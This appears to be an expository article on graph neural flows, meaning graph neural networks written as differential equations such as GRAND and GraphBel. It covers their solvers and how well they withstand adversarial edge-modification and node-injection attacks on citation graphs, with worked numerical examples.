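# Graph neural networks as differential equations, and their resistance to adversarial attacks

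## Graph neural networks, differential equations and attacks on graphs

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked to one another, such as papers that cite papers or accounts that follow accounts. It computes a description of each item from that item's own data and the data of the items linked to it, usually in a small, fixed number of layers. A graph neural flow replaces the layers with a differential equation, so the descriptions change continuously over time. Both kinds of model can fail badly when somebody tampers with the links or adds false items. Song, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations*, argued that flows are inherently better than layered networks at withstanding changes to the links. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argued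 that the usual notion of stability is not enough to protect a flow, and that flows whose equations conserve an energy do much better than other flows.

### Graphs and their matrices

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links two nodes. In Cora, a graph used in most experiments on this subject, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features, which in Cora record the words that occur in the paper. These lists are the rows of the feature matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has an entry for each pair of nodes $u$ and $v$, which is 1 if an edge links them and 0 if not. A node's degree is its number of edges, and the diagonal matrix $D$ lists the degrees.

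The graph Laplacian is the difference $L = D - A$. Applied to a column $x$ with one number per node, it gives each node $v$ the sum of its differences from its neighbours:

$$(Lx)_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} (x_v - x_u)$$

Suppose three nodes in a row, a–b–c, have the values 4, 1 and 1. The Laplacian assigns 3 to node a, because its value is 3 more than that of its only neighbour. It assigns −3 to b, and 0 to c because c has the same value as b.

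Multiplying by $A$ adds up the neighbours' values, so a node with a hundred neighbours gets far larger numbers than a node with two. Normalisation corrects for this. The matrix $D^{-1}A$ replaces each node's value with the average of its neighbours' values. The symmetric form $D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$ weights the edge between $u$ and $v$ by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is degree. Subtracting either matrix from the identity matrix $I$ gives a normalised Laplacian, and Song and colleagues use "graph Laplacian" to mean the symmetric one. The eigenvalues of the symmetric Laplacian lie between 0 and 2 (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). The eigenvalues of the symmetric normalised adjacency matrix therefore lie between −1 and 1, so repeated multiplication by that matrix cannot make the features grow without limit.

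### Message passing and node classification

Graph neural networks work by message passing: each node updates its features by combining them with those of its neighbours. The best-known version is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling published in 2017. One GCN layer computes

$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\, H^{(k)}\, W^{(k)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

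Here $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$, and $\tilde{D}$ is the degree matrix of $A+I$. In each layer, the learned matrix $W^{(k)}$ first recombines the features of each node separately. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ then replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours'. The sum includes the node's own features because adding $I$ links every node to itself. Finally, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to every entry, typically one that sets negative values to zero. After one layer a node's features depend on its neighbours, after two layers on its neighbours' neighbours as well, and so on.

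The comparisons repeatedly include two models related to GCN. A graph attention network (GAT) computes each edge's weight from the features of the two nodes it joins, whereas GCN computes it from their degrees. APPNP first runs an ordinary neural network on each node separately, then spreads the results along the edges, mixing a fixed share of each node's initial result back in at every step.

Nearly all of these experiments use node classification, such as sorting the papers in Cora into seven subject areas. The last layer produces one score per class for each node, and training adjusts the weights to fit the scores to the training nodes' labels. Accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model labels correctly. In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, but their labels are hidden. In the inductive setting, they are added only after training, as when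 new users join a social network.

### From residual networks to neural ODEs

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) specifies how fast a quantity changes as a function of its current value, $\mathrm{d}z/\mathrm{d}t = f(z)$. Many curves satisfy the equation, and an initial condition, the value $z(0)$, normally determines which one applies.

Few such equations have a solution in closed form, and computers approximate the rest with a solver. Euler's method is the simplest solver. It treats the rate of change as constant over a short step of length $h$ and moves ahead by that much:

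$$z(t+h) \approx z(t) + h\, f(z(t))$$

A computed solution can be unstable even when the equation is stable. For $\mathrm{d}z/\mathrm{d}t = -z$ with $z(0) = 1$, the exact value at time 1 is about 0.368. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 give 0.349, and two steps of length 0.5 give 0.25. With steps of length 3, the method produces −2, then 4, then −8, although the true solution shrinks steadily towards zero.

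Residual networks, a standard design in image recognition, have the form of Euler's method. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, $z_{k+1} = z_k + F_k(z_k)$, which is an Euler step of length 1. A neural ODE, an idea from 2018, replaces these discrete steps with a differential equation in which $f$ is a neural network. The data supply the initial condition, and the output is the state that a solver reaches at a final time $T$. Training adjusts the weights inside $f$. In a graph neural flow, the state holds the features of all nodes, and the edges determine which nodes influence one another.

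In practice, continuous models can be close to layered ones. Zhao and colleagues solved their flows by Euler's method with a step of 1 up to time 3, to compare them fairly with three-layer networks. Their continuous models therefore perform three discrete updates, and a theorem about the exact equation applies to them only to the extent that these three coarse steps stay close to the exact solution.

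### What the attacker may do

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the data that causes a model to make mistakes. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a standardised test suite, classifies attacks on graphs by when they happen, what the attacker changes and what the attacker knows.

The moment matters because training may absorb or amplify the damage. In an evasion attack the model has finished training on clean data, and the attacker corrupts what it sees afterwards. In a poisoning attack the corruption comes first and the model trains on it. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write both as one problem, in which the attacker looks for the altered matrix $\tilde{A}$ that maximises the model's loss:

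$$\max_{\tilde{A}}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The budget constraint lets the attacker change at most $\Delta$ edges, or $2\Delta$ entries of the symmetric adjacency matrix. Under evasion, the weights $\theta$ come from training on $A$ and stay fixed. Under poisoning, they come from training on $\tilde{A}$, so every candidate change also changes the model, which makes the attacker's problem harder.

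A modification attack changes existing edges or features, which requires access to other people's records. An injection attack leaves these unchanged and adds malicious nodes, such as fake accounts or fake papers. This adds rows and columns to the adjacency matrix, and the attacker chooses the new edges and the new nodes' features. The budget limits the number of new nodes, the number of edges each can have and the range of their features.

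These budgets are larger than they look. Zhao and colleagues allowed 60 new nodes on Cora with up to 20 edges each, following the limits in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022). That adds only about 2% to the number of nodes, but up to 1,200 edges, or 22% of the original number. On the larger graph PubMed, 200 new nodes with up to 100 edges each could add 45% to the number of edges. For modification attacks, Zhao and colleagues altered between 5% and 25% of the edges.

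A white-box attacker knows the target model and all its weights, and can compute directly which change hurts it most. A transfer attacker lacks the model but has the graph and the training labels, so it trains a substitute, usually a GCN, attacks that, and uses the resulting graph against the real target. The papers call this setting black-box. Zheng and colleagues adopt it in their benchmark but warn that nobody can expect a defence to stay entirely secret.

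Finally, an attack may be targeted, going after chosen nodes, or untargeted, aiming to lower accuracy over the whole test set.

### Six attack algorithms

Nettack and Metattack modify an existing graph. Nettack targets one node at a time. It replaces the network with a simplified linear model and greedily picks the edge and feature changes that do the most harm while remaining hard to notice. Metattack is a poisoning method that differentiates through the training procedure to compute meta-gradients, which measure how the loss after training would respond to a change in each edge. It uses these to change the most damaging edges one by one.

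The other four inject nodes. PGD injection connects the new nodes at random and tunes only their features, using projected gradient descent. It repeatedly moves the features a step in the harmful direction and pulls any value outside the permitted range back inside. TDGIA (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) prefers to connect new nodes to nodes of low degree, where one more neighbour carries more weight. It then tunes the features with a loss that stops targeting nodes the substitute already gets thoroughly wrong. SPEIT, the open-source attack of the team that won the 2020 KDD-CUP contest on attacking and defending graph models, also adds nodes first and generates their features afterwards. MetaGIA, from Chen and colleagues, optimises edges and features in turn and selects the edges using meta-gradients, as Metattack does.

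### The test graphs and the meaning of an accuracy figure

Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Polblogs recur in this research. The first three are citation graphs. In Polblogs, the nodes are American political blogs from the time of the 2004 election, the edges are hyperlinks, and the two classes are liberal and conservative. Polblogs has no node features of its own. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark introduced refined versions of Cora and Citeseer with fewer and denser features, and Song and colleagues used refined versions of all three citation graphs.

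| Graph | Nodes (standard) | Edges (standard) | Features (standard) | Nodes (refined) | Edges (refined) | Features (refined) | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 2,680 | 5,148 | 302 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 3,191 | 4,172 | 768 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 19,717 | 44,325 | 500 | 3 |
| Polblogs | about 1,200 | about 16,700 | none | – | – | – | 2 |

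Figures can be compared safely within one table, but comparisons between tables from different papers are doubtful, even when the graph has the same name. On Cora without any attack, GAT reached 87.6% in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues and 79.7% in those of Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues tested only on low-degree nodes, which Zheng and colleagues had found to be the easiest to attack.

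Judging robustness from a table requires both the accuracy on clean data and the accuracy under attack. When Song and colleagues used the SPEIT attack on PubMed, the accuracy of RobustGCN, a network built to withstand attacks, went from 75.55% to 75.54%. GNNGuard, a defence that filters out suspicious edges, fell further, from 84.80% to 84.36%, but was still almost nine points more accurate than RobustGCN under attack.

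Two low accuracy levels are also useful for comparison. The first is 61.75%, which a network that ignores the edges reached on Cora in the tests of Chen and colleagues. Injection does not affect this network, since the original nodes keep their features, so a graph network that drops below that level would have done better without the graph. The second is 35.82%, which two quite different networks both reached in the SPEIT tests on Cora, with almost no variation between runs. Each network probably assigned every test node to the same class.

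A model that stays accurate under one attack may still fail under a stronger one, so each attack gives only an upper limit on the model's robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 proposed defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. They built adaptive attacks for seven of the defences, and all seven lost much of their reported advantage. Some defences appear strong only because the gradients that guide the attacker are uninformative, a fault known as gradient masking.

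### Changing the graph changes the operator

An attack that changes a graph's edges alters both the input to a graph neural network and the computation performed on it, whereas an attack on an image classifier changes only the pixels. Song and colleagues point out that adding or removing an edge produces a different Laplacian.

If an attacker adds an edge between a and c in the row of three nodes and leaves the values 4, 1 and 1 unchanged, the Laplacian's output at c changes from 0 to −3. The new edge also changes the symmetric normalised weights of existing edges. For example, the degree of a rises from 1 to 2, so the weight of the edge between a and b falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

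For a flow, this means that an attack can change the initial condition, the equation, or both. Changing the features changes only the initial condition, so the disturbed solution still obeys the original equation. Changing the edges changes the equation, which is why Zhao and colleagues count the adjacency matrix among its parameters, along with the learned weights. Injecting nodes changes both, because it adds components to the state and terms to the equations of the nodes that the injected ones link to. A guarantee about solutions that start close together therefore does not cover changed edges, which need separate theorems.

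## How message passing becomes a differential equation

### From averaging to a flow

In its simplest form, message passing replaces each node's features with the average of its neighbours' features. The update is $x \leftarrow Ax$, where $A$ is row-stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row adds up to 1. From here on, $A$ stands for an averaging matrix of this kind, such as the adjacency matrix with each row divided by the node's degree. Writing the update as a move away from the current value changes nothing:

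$$x \leftarrow x + (Ax - x)$$

A step length $h$ makes the move shorter:

$$x \leftarrow x + h\,(Ax - x)$$

With $h = 1$ the two copies of $x$ cancel and the ordinary layer returns. With $h = 0.1$ each node goes only a tenth of the way to its neighbours' average, and ten such steps cover the same stretch of time as one layer. Dividing the change in $x$ by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives the flow:

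$$\frac{\mathrm{d}x}{\mathrm{d}t} = (A - I)\,x$$

The ordinary layer is therefore one step of Euler's method, of length 1, for this equation. Because each row of $A$ adds up to 1, the equation for a single node $i$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}x_i}{\mathrm{d}t} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i)$$

Each neighbour pulls the node's value towards its own at a rate proportional to the difference between the two values. Heat spreads through a solid by the same rule, so researchers call this a heat or diffusion equation.

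The correspondence covers only part of a real network. The survey *From Continuous Dynamics to Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2023) treats GCN's multiplication by the normalised adjacency matrix as a unit Euler step of heat flow, and introduces the learned matrix $W$ and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ separately. Because $W$ and $\sigma$ act on the whole sum in a GCN layer, they do not become negligible as the step shrinks, so the full layer is not an Euler step of the heat equation.

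When $A$ is constant, the flow has an exact solution, the matrix exponential:

$$x(t) = e^{t(A-I)}x(0) = e^{-t}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{t^k}{k!}\,A^k x(0)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted mixture of the features after zero, one, two and more averaging steps. At time 1, the weights are 37% for the original features, 37% for one averaging step, 18% for two, and 8% for all further steps combined. Three ordinary layers carry information at most three edges. In the exact flow, every node affects every other node connected to it by some path at any time $t > 0$. An injected node therefore affects its whole connected component, although its influence falls quickly with distance.

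### Three nodes in a row

The path a–b–c shows how far a flow and its one-step version can diverge. Let a start with the value 1 and the other two with 0. Nodes a and c have b as their only neighbour, and b averages over both ends:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix leaves the pattern $(1,1,1)$ unchanged, turns $(1,0,-1)$ into zero and reverses the sign of $(1,-1,1)$. Its eigenvalues are therefore 1, 0 and −1, and those of $A - I$ are 0, −1 and −2. The starting values are a quarter of the first pattern, half of the second and a quarter of the third. In the flow, each pattern decays at its own rate:

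$$x(t) = \tfrac14(1,1,1) + \tfrac12 e^{-t}(1,0,-1) + \tfrac14 e^{-2t}(1,-1,1)$$

At time 0 this equals $(1,0,0)$, the starting values. The values are about 0.468, 0.216 and 0.100 at time 1, and about 0.276, 0.249 and 0.226 at time 3. All three tend to ¼ as time increases.

Ordinary layers never converge here. The first produces $(0, ½, 0)$, the second $(½, 0, ½)$, and the outputs keep alternating because the two ends and the middle exchange values at every layer. GCN avoids this particular fault by linking every node to itself. The eigenvalues of the averaging matrix are then 1, ½ and −⅙, so repeated layers converge too.

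The limit is ¼ rather than ⅓ because the flow preserves the degree-weighted average of the values, and a has one of the four edge ends while b has two. If b rather than a started with the value 1, all three nodes would tend to ½. In this flow, a disturbance at a well-connected node changes the final values more than the same disturbance at a node with few connections.

### Early continuous models

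Neural ODEs came from work on image recognition and time series, not graphs. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) replaced six residual blocks of an image classifier with an ODE and tested the new classifier on handwritten digits. It had an error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the residual network.

*Graph Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea to graphs by replacing residual graph layers with the equation $\mathrm{d}H/\mathrm{d}s = F(H)$. Here $F$ is itself a graph network and can contain several convolutions with learned weights and nonlinear functions. The equation has exactly one solution for each starting point if $F$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

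Tests by Poli and colleagues give little reason to credit continuity for any gain. On Citeseer, a two-layer GCN with matching architecture and training settings reached 71.2% accuracy. The flow reached 72.5% with a solver that evaluated $F$ four times. It reached only 68.3% with an adaptive solver, which computed the flow more faithfully but needed 158 evaluations to keep its error within bounds. Poli and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, and wrote that they saw no reason to expect an improvement from continuity alone.

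A different construction, CGNN, starts from a process that repeatedly spreads the features along edges and adds the original ones back. Xhonneux, Qu and Tang (2019), in *Continuous Graph Neural Networks*, wrote this process as $H_{n+1} = AH_n + H_0$ and turned the resulting sum into an integral. That led them to an equation containing the matrix logarithm $\ln A$, which is too expensive to compute, so they replaced it with its first-order approximation $A - I$:

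$$\frac{\mathrm{d}H}{\mathrm{d}t} = (A - I)H + E, \qquad H(0) = E$$

The matrix $E$ holds the encoded node features. The approximation is good only for eigenvalues close to 1. At an eigenvalue of 0.1, the logarithm is −2.3, but the approximation is −0.9. CGNN is therefore best understood as the averaging flow with a constant source, since it is only loosely the continuous form of the original process.

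To prevent oscillation, Xhonneux and colleagues used a different matrix, $A = \frac{\alpha}{2}(I + S)$, where $S$ is the symmetric normalised adjacency matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. All its eigenvalues lie between 0 and $\alpha$, so the flow converges to $(I-A)^{-1}E$. On the three-node path with $\alpha = 0.8$ and the same initial features, the limit is about $(2.33, 1.41, 0.67)$. The nodes remain distinguishable because the source keeps supplying the initial features. A second version adds a term $H(W - I)$, in which a learned matrix $W$ lets the feature channels interact.

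### GRAND: diffusion with learned conductivity

Most of the flows in the robustness experiments descend from Graph Neural Diffusion, or GRAND, which Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues (2021), in *GRAND*, derived from the physics of heat. (An unrelated defence, the Graph Random Neural Network, has the same short name.) Heat flows between two points at a rate equal to the temperature difference times the conductivity of the material, and the temperature of a point changes by the net amount that arrives. On a graph, the gradient gives the difference along each edge, and the divergence adds up the values on the edges of a node:

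$$(\nabla x)_{ij} = x_j - x_i, \qquad (\operatorname{div} F)_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} F_{ij}$$

For the path with values 4, 1 and 1, the gradient is −3 from a to b and 0 from b to c. Taking the divergence of this gradient gives −3 at a, 3 at b and 0 at c, which is the output of the graph Laplacian with the sign reversed. Multiplying each difference by a diffusivity $a(x_i, x_j)$ before adding them up gives the GRAND equation:

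$$\frac{\mathrm{d}x_i}{\mathrm{d}t} = \sum_{j \in N(i)} a(x_i, x_j)\,(x_j - x_i)$$

The diffusivity plays the role of conductivity, and the model learns it by means of attention. Two trained matrices, $W_K$ and $W_Q$, give each pair of linked nodes a score. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum over the neighbours, then turns these into weights that add up to 1 for each node:

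$$a(x_i, x_j) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_K x_i)^{\top} W_Q x_j}{d_k}$$

The constant $d_k$ scales the scores. GRAND averages the weights from several such attention functions. The averaged weights form a matrix $A(X)$, which gives $\mathrm{d}X/\mathrm{d}t = (A(X) - I)X$. This is the flow derived above, with learned weights instead of equal ones.

The analogy with heat is incomplete because message passing need not conserve the total. A wall conducts heat equally well in both directions, so one side gains whatever the other loses. Attention weights generally differ in the two directions, $a_{ij} \neq a_{ji}$, and the weights in plain averaging can too. On the three-node path, the sum of the values falls from 1 to 0.78 by time 1.

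In GRAND, a linear encoder first compresses each node's input features into a shorter vector, and these vectors form $X(0)$. The flow runs until time $T$, and a linear decoder turns $X(T)$ into class scores. The flow has no matrix that mixes feature channels and no nonlinear function apart from the attention, and it uses the same $W_K$ and $W_Q$ throughout, so GRAND has few parameters. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, its linear version reached 71.9% accuracy with about 70,000 parameters, while GAT reached 73.7% with more than 20 times as many.

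Chamberlain and colleagues tested three versions:

- GRAND-l, the linear version, computes the attention weights once and keeps them constant, so the solution is $e^{(A-I)T}X(0)$.
- GRAND-nl recomputes the weights from the current features whenever the solver evaluates the equation.
- GRAND-nl-rw also changes the graph. It first adds edges between nodes that diffusion connects strongly, then keeps only those whose attention weight exceeds a threshold.

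The linear version was the most accurate of the three on Cora's standard split, at 84.7%, compared with 83.6% for GRAND-nl and 82.9% for the rewired version. GAT reached 82.8%. On Citeseer, GRAND-nl came last at 70.8%, while the other two reached 73.3% and 73.6%. Updating the attention during the flow did not help on either graph.

Attacks on features also affect the linear and nonlinear versions differently. In GRAND-nl, altered features change only the starting point, but in GRAND-l they also change the matrix $A$, because its constant weights depend on the initial features. A theorem that compares two solutions of one fixed equation therefore does not apply directly to GRAND-l when the attacker controls the features used to compute its weights.

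### Slowing diffusion at sharp differences

Averaging blurs the boundary between two classes just as it blurs noise. Image processing met this problem decades earlier, since smoothing a photograph removes its grain and its outlines together. One remedy, the Beltrami flow, treats a picture as a surface whose height is the brightness $x$. For greyscale images the diffusivity is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 \lVert \nabla x \rVert^2}}$$

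where $\alpha$ sets the scale of brightness relative to distance. With $\alpha = 1$, the diffusivity is 1 in a flat area, about 0.32 where the gradient is 3, and about 0.1 where it is 10. Small fluctuations even out and outlines survive.

The first graph model to take its name from this flow does not contain the formula. In BLEND, which Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues (2021), in *Beltrami Flow and Neural Diffusion on Graphs*, introduced as an extension of GRAND, each node has position coordinates $u_i$ as well as features $x_i$. The two diffuse together as one vector $z_i = (u_i, \alpha x_i)$:

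$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_i}{\mathrm{d}t} = \sum_{j} a(z_i, z_j)\,(z_j - z_i)$$

The diffusivity is again learned attention, so it need not be small where neighbouring features differ sharply. Han and colleagues point out that BLEND has the same dynamics as GRAND, with positions attached. The positions seem to improve accuracy on clean data. When the BLEND team removed them, accuracy fell on every graph in their comparison except one, where it stayed the same.

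BLEND computes its positions from the edges before the flow begins, for instance from random walks, so an attacker who changes edges also changes the flow's starting point. Song and colleagues left positions out of all the models they compared, which made BLEND identical to GRAND, and they report the two as a single model. Their results therefore don't show how robust BLEND is when it uses positions.

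Song and colleagues did put the image-processing idea into the equation itself. They measured how much a node differs from its surroundings by the gradient norm

$$\lVert \nabla z_u \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{v \in N(u)} \lVert z_v - z_u \rVert^2}$$

and divided by it. Let $w_{uv}$ be the attention weight. In the notation of Han and colleagues, mean curvature flow is

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_u}{\mathrm{d}t} = \sum_{v \in N(u)} w_{uv}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert \nabla z_u \rVert} + \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla z_v \rVert}\right)(z_v - z_u)$$

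and the graph Beltrami flow, or GraphBel, divides once more by the norm at the receiving node:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_u}{\mathrm{d}t} = \sum_{v \in N(u)} w_{uv}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert \nabla z_u \rVert^2} + \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla z_u \rVert\,\lVert \nabla z_v \rVert}\right)(z_v - z_u)$$

Two linked nodes with no other neighbours show the effect. If their values differ by $g$, the gradient norm at each node is $g$. With an attention weight of 1, each node moves towards the other at speed $g$ under heat flow, 2 under mean curvature flow and $2/g$ under Beltrami flow.

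| Gap between the two nodes | Heat flow | Mean curvature flow | Beltrami flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Heat flow reduces the largest feature differences fastest, while Beltrami flow reduces small differences quickly and nearly stops at large ones. Beltrami flow could therefore help against injected nodes whose features are far from those of their targets, because little would diffuse between them.

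The formula is awkward to compute, since its coefficients grow without limit as neighbouring features become equal, and a solver would need ever shorter steps. The matrix form that Song and colleagues give for their model passes the reciprocal norms through a softmax first:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}Z}{\mathrm{d}t} = \big(A(Z) \odot B(Z) - \Psi(Z)\big)Z$$

Here $B$ holds the softmax values, $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ contains the row sums of $A \odot B$. If the softmax runs over each node's neighbours, as in attention, it preserves the ranking of the neighbours but discards the overall scale. In the two-node example, each node has only one neighbour, so the softmax gives that neighbour a weight of 1 whatever the gap, and GraphBel becomes ordinary heat flow. With several neighbours, the softmax still favours the closer ones, but less strongly. On a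 path with values 4, 1 and 0, the original Beltrami coefficients at the middle node are 0.21 for the distant neighbour and 0.42 for the close one, and the softmax changes them to 0.45 and 0.55.

Multiplying two sets of normalised weights also makes well-connected nodes change more slowly in GraphBel than in GRAND. When a node with $d$ neighbours gives them all equal attention, its row of $A \odot B$ adds up to $1/d$, whereas in GRAND every row adds up to 1. This also slows nodes to which an attacker has added many edges, so any extra robustness of GraphBel could come from slower diffusion as well as from its treatment of sharp differences.

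GraphBel also differs from the original GRAND in its architecture. It stacks three or four flows, each preceded by its own linear map, and limits the size of $W_K$ and $W_Q$ so that the attention scores cannot react too strongly to a change in the features. Song and colleagues also stacked three flows in their version of GRAND, because the original with a single flow performed badly in their setting.

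Other models change the time derivative. GraphCON uses a second derivative, as in the equation of a swinging pendulum, and FROND uses a fractional one. HANG instead obtains its equation from a learned energy function.

### Solvers and the limit on the step size

The choice of solver decides how much of the continuous equation remains. Explicit methods, such as Euler's, compute the next state directly from the current one. Runge–Kutta methods, also explicit, evaluate the equation several times within a step and combine the results. The common fourth-order version, RK4, uses four evaluations. Implicit methods define the next state by an equation that contains that state on both sides. With $\tau$ for the step length and $X^{(k)}$ for the state after $k$ steps, the implicit version of Euler's method requires the solution of a linear system at each step:

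$$\big(I - \tau(A(X^{(k)}) - I)\big)X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)}$$

On the three-node path, these methods give the following values at time 1.

| Method | Node a | Node b | Node c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | 0.468 | 0.216 | 0.100 |
| Euler, one step of 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Euler, two steps of 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Euler, ten steps of 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.223 | 0.103 |
| RK4, one step of 1 | 0.521 | 0.167 | 0.146 |
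| Implicit Euler, one step of 1 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

After one explicit Euler step, c has received nothing from a, which is two edges away. Implicit Euler gives c a positive value after one step, because it solves a system that links all nodes in a connected component. This is why Chamberlain and colleagues describe implicit steps as diffusion over several edges.

They proved that explicit Euler is stable for $0 < \tau < 1$ and implicit Euler for every positive $\tau$. The argument for the explicit method is short. A step gives node $i$ the value

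$$\big(1 - \tau(1 - a_{ii})\big)x_i + \tau \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,x_j$$

These coefficients add up to 1, and for $\tau < 1$ none of them is negative, so each new value is an average of old ones and stays within their range. For $\tau > 1$, a node without a link to itself has a negative coefficient for its own value, and errors can grow. With $\tau = 1.5$ on the three-node path, the pattern $(1,-1,1)$ doubles in size and changes sign at every step. After ten steps, the value at a exceeds 250. The condition $\tau < 1$ is sufficient for stability but not always necessary. If every node on the path also has a link to itself, steps up to about 1.7 are stable.

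Zhao and colleagues used Euler's method with a step of 1, so the GRAND model they attacked performed three rounds of ordinary attention-weighted averaging with shared weights. Any robustness it showed in their experiments therefore cannot come from continuous time.

The theorem does not extend to every explicit method. Adams methods reuse the rates of change from several earlier steps. On Cora, Chamberlain and colleagues found the explicit Adams–Bashforth method stable only at a very small step size of 0.005, while the implicit Adams–Moulton method was stable at every step size they tried.

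Adaptive solvers adjust the step size as they run. Dormand–Prince, the usual choice, computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate from shared evaluations and takes the difference between them as the error. The solver shortens the step if the error exceeds a tolerance and lengthens the next step if the error is well below it. The number of evaluations, the nearest equivalent to a number of layers, therefore depends on the data and the trained weights. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, works badly with these solvers because the randomness shows up in the error estimate, and the solver shortens its steps towards zero.

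Solving the equation less accurately can improve node classification. Chamberlain and colleagues found that setting the solver's tolerances 10 to 1,000 times looser than the defaults improved both predictions and speed. This finding and the poor result of the 158-evaluation model on Citeseer suggest that trained flows depend partly on their solvers' errors.

Adaptive solving is also slow. When Song and colleagues timed it on Citeseer, one Beltrami diffusion took 66 milliseconds with Dormand–Prince, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for one aggregation step of GAT. With the fixed-step implicit Adams solver, the time rose from 9.8 to 48.1 milliseconds as the reported step size went from 1 to 10, although longer steps should require less computation. The reported step size may actually be the number of steps, or the flow may have run for longer. Either way, the step size of 2 reported for their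 main experiments does not show how closely those models followed the continuous equation.

### Training through the solver

Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the equation. The direct way is to treat each solver step as a layer and apply backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output backwards. This gives the exact gradient of the computed result, but the program has to store every intermediate state, so memory use grows with the number of evaluations.

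The adjoint method avoids that storage. Chen and colleagues, in the neural ODE paper, define the adjoint $a(t) = \partial L / \partial z(t)$, which measures how the loss $L$ would respond to a small change in the state at time $t$. It satisfies a differential equation of its own:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}a}{\mathrm{d}t} = -a(t)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

A solver runs this equation backwards from $T$ to 0, reconstructs the state $z(t)$ along the way, and accumulates the gradient for the weights. Memory use does not depend on the number of steps. Early versions of the paper reported that the backward pass needed about half as many evaluations as the forward pass. In 2026, Vanni and colleagues traced this figure to a logging error, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8.

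The adjoint method introduces numerical error, since the states it reconstructs may not match those from the forward pass. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020) rejects it for this reason and uses direct backpropagation, which needs more memory. The error is particularly bad for diffusion, because a flow that shrinks differences going forwards enlarges them going backwards. On the three-node path, an error in the pattern $(1,-1,1)$ grows by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400, over three units of time. Poli and colleagues mention the compromise of storing the state at a few moments and restarting the reconstruction from each one. For BLEND, Chamberlain and colleagues used direct backpropagation on Cora and Citeseer and the adjoint method on larger graphs, where memory was limited.

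A white-box attacker also needs gradients, but with respect to the features and edges instead of the weights, and obtains them through the same solver. If the adjoint method computes these gradients inaccurately, the attack becomes weaker while the model remains just as vulnerable, which is a form of gradient masking.

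## How node features smooth out over time

### Dirichlet energy and its decay

Flows built on averaging bring linked nodes closer together, and the Dirichlet energy measures how far this has gone. It is the sum of squared feature differences across edges:

$$E(X) = \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(X^{\top} L X)$$

On the path a–b–c, the values 4, 1 and 1 have an energy of 9, and three equal values have an energy of 0. Cai and Wang proposed using the energy to measure over-smoothing in 2020, according to *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026).

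For plain averaging on a connected graph, the energy has an exact formula. The matrix $I - A$ has eigenvalues $0 = \lambda_1 < \lambda_2 \le \dots \le \lambda_n$. Its eigenvectors $\varphi_k$ are orthogonal if each node counts in proportion to its degree. Writing the starting values as $x(0) = \sum_k c_k \varphi_k$, with eigenvectors of length 1, gives

$$x(t) = \sum_k c_k\, e^{-\lambda_k t} \varphi_k, \qquad E(t) = \sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2\, e^{-2\lambda_k t} \;\le\; e^{-2\lambda_2 t} E(0)$$

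The second formula follows from $L = D(I - A)$, which makes the cross terms vanish. Every term with a nonzero eigenvalue decays at least as fast as the $\lambda_2$ term, so $\lambda_2$, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, sets the rate.

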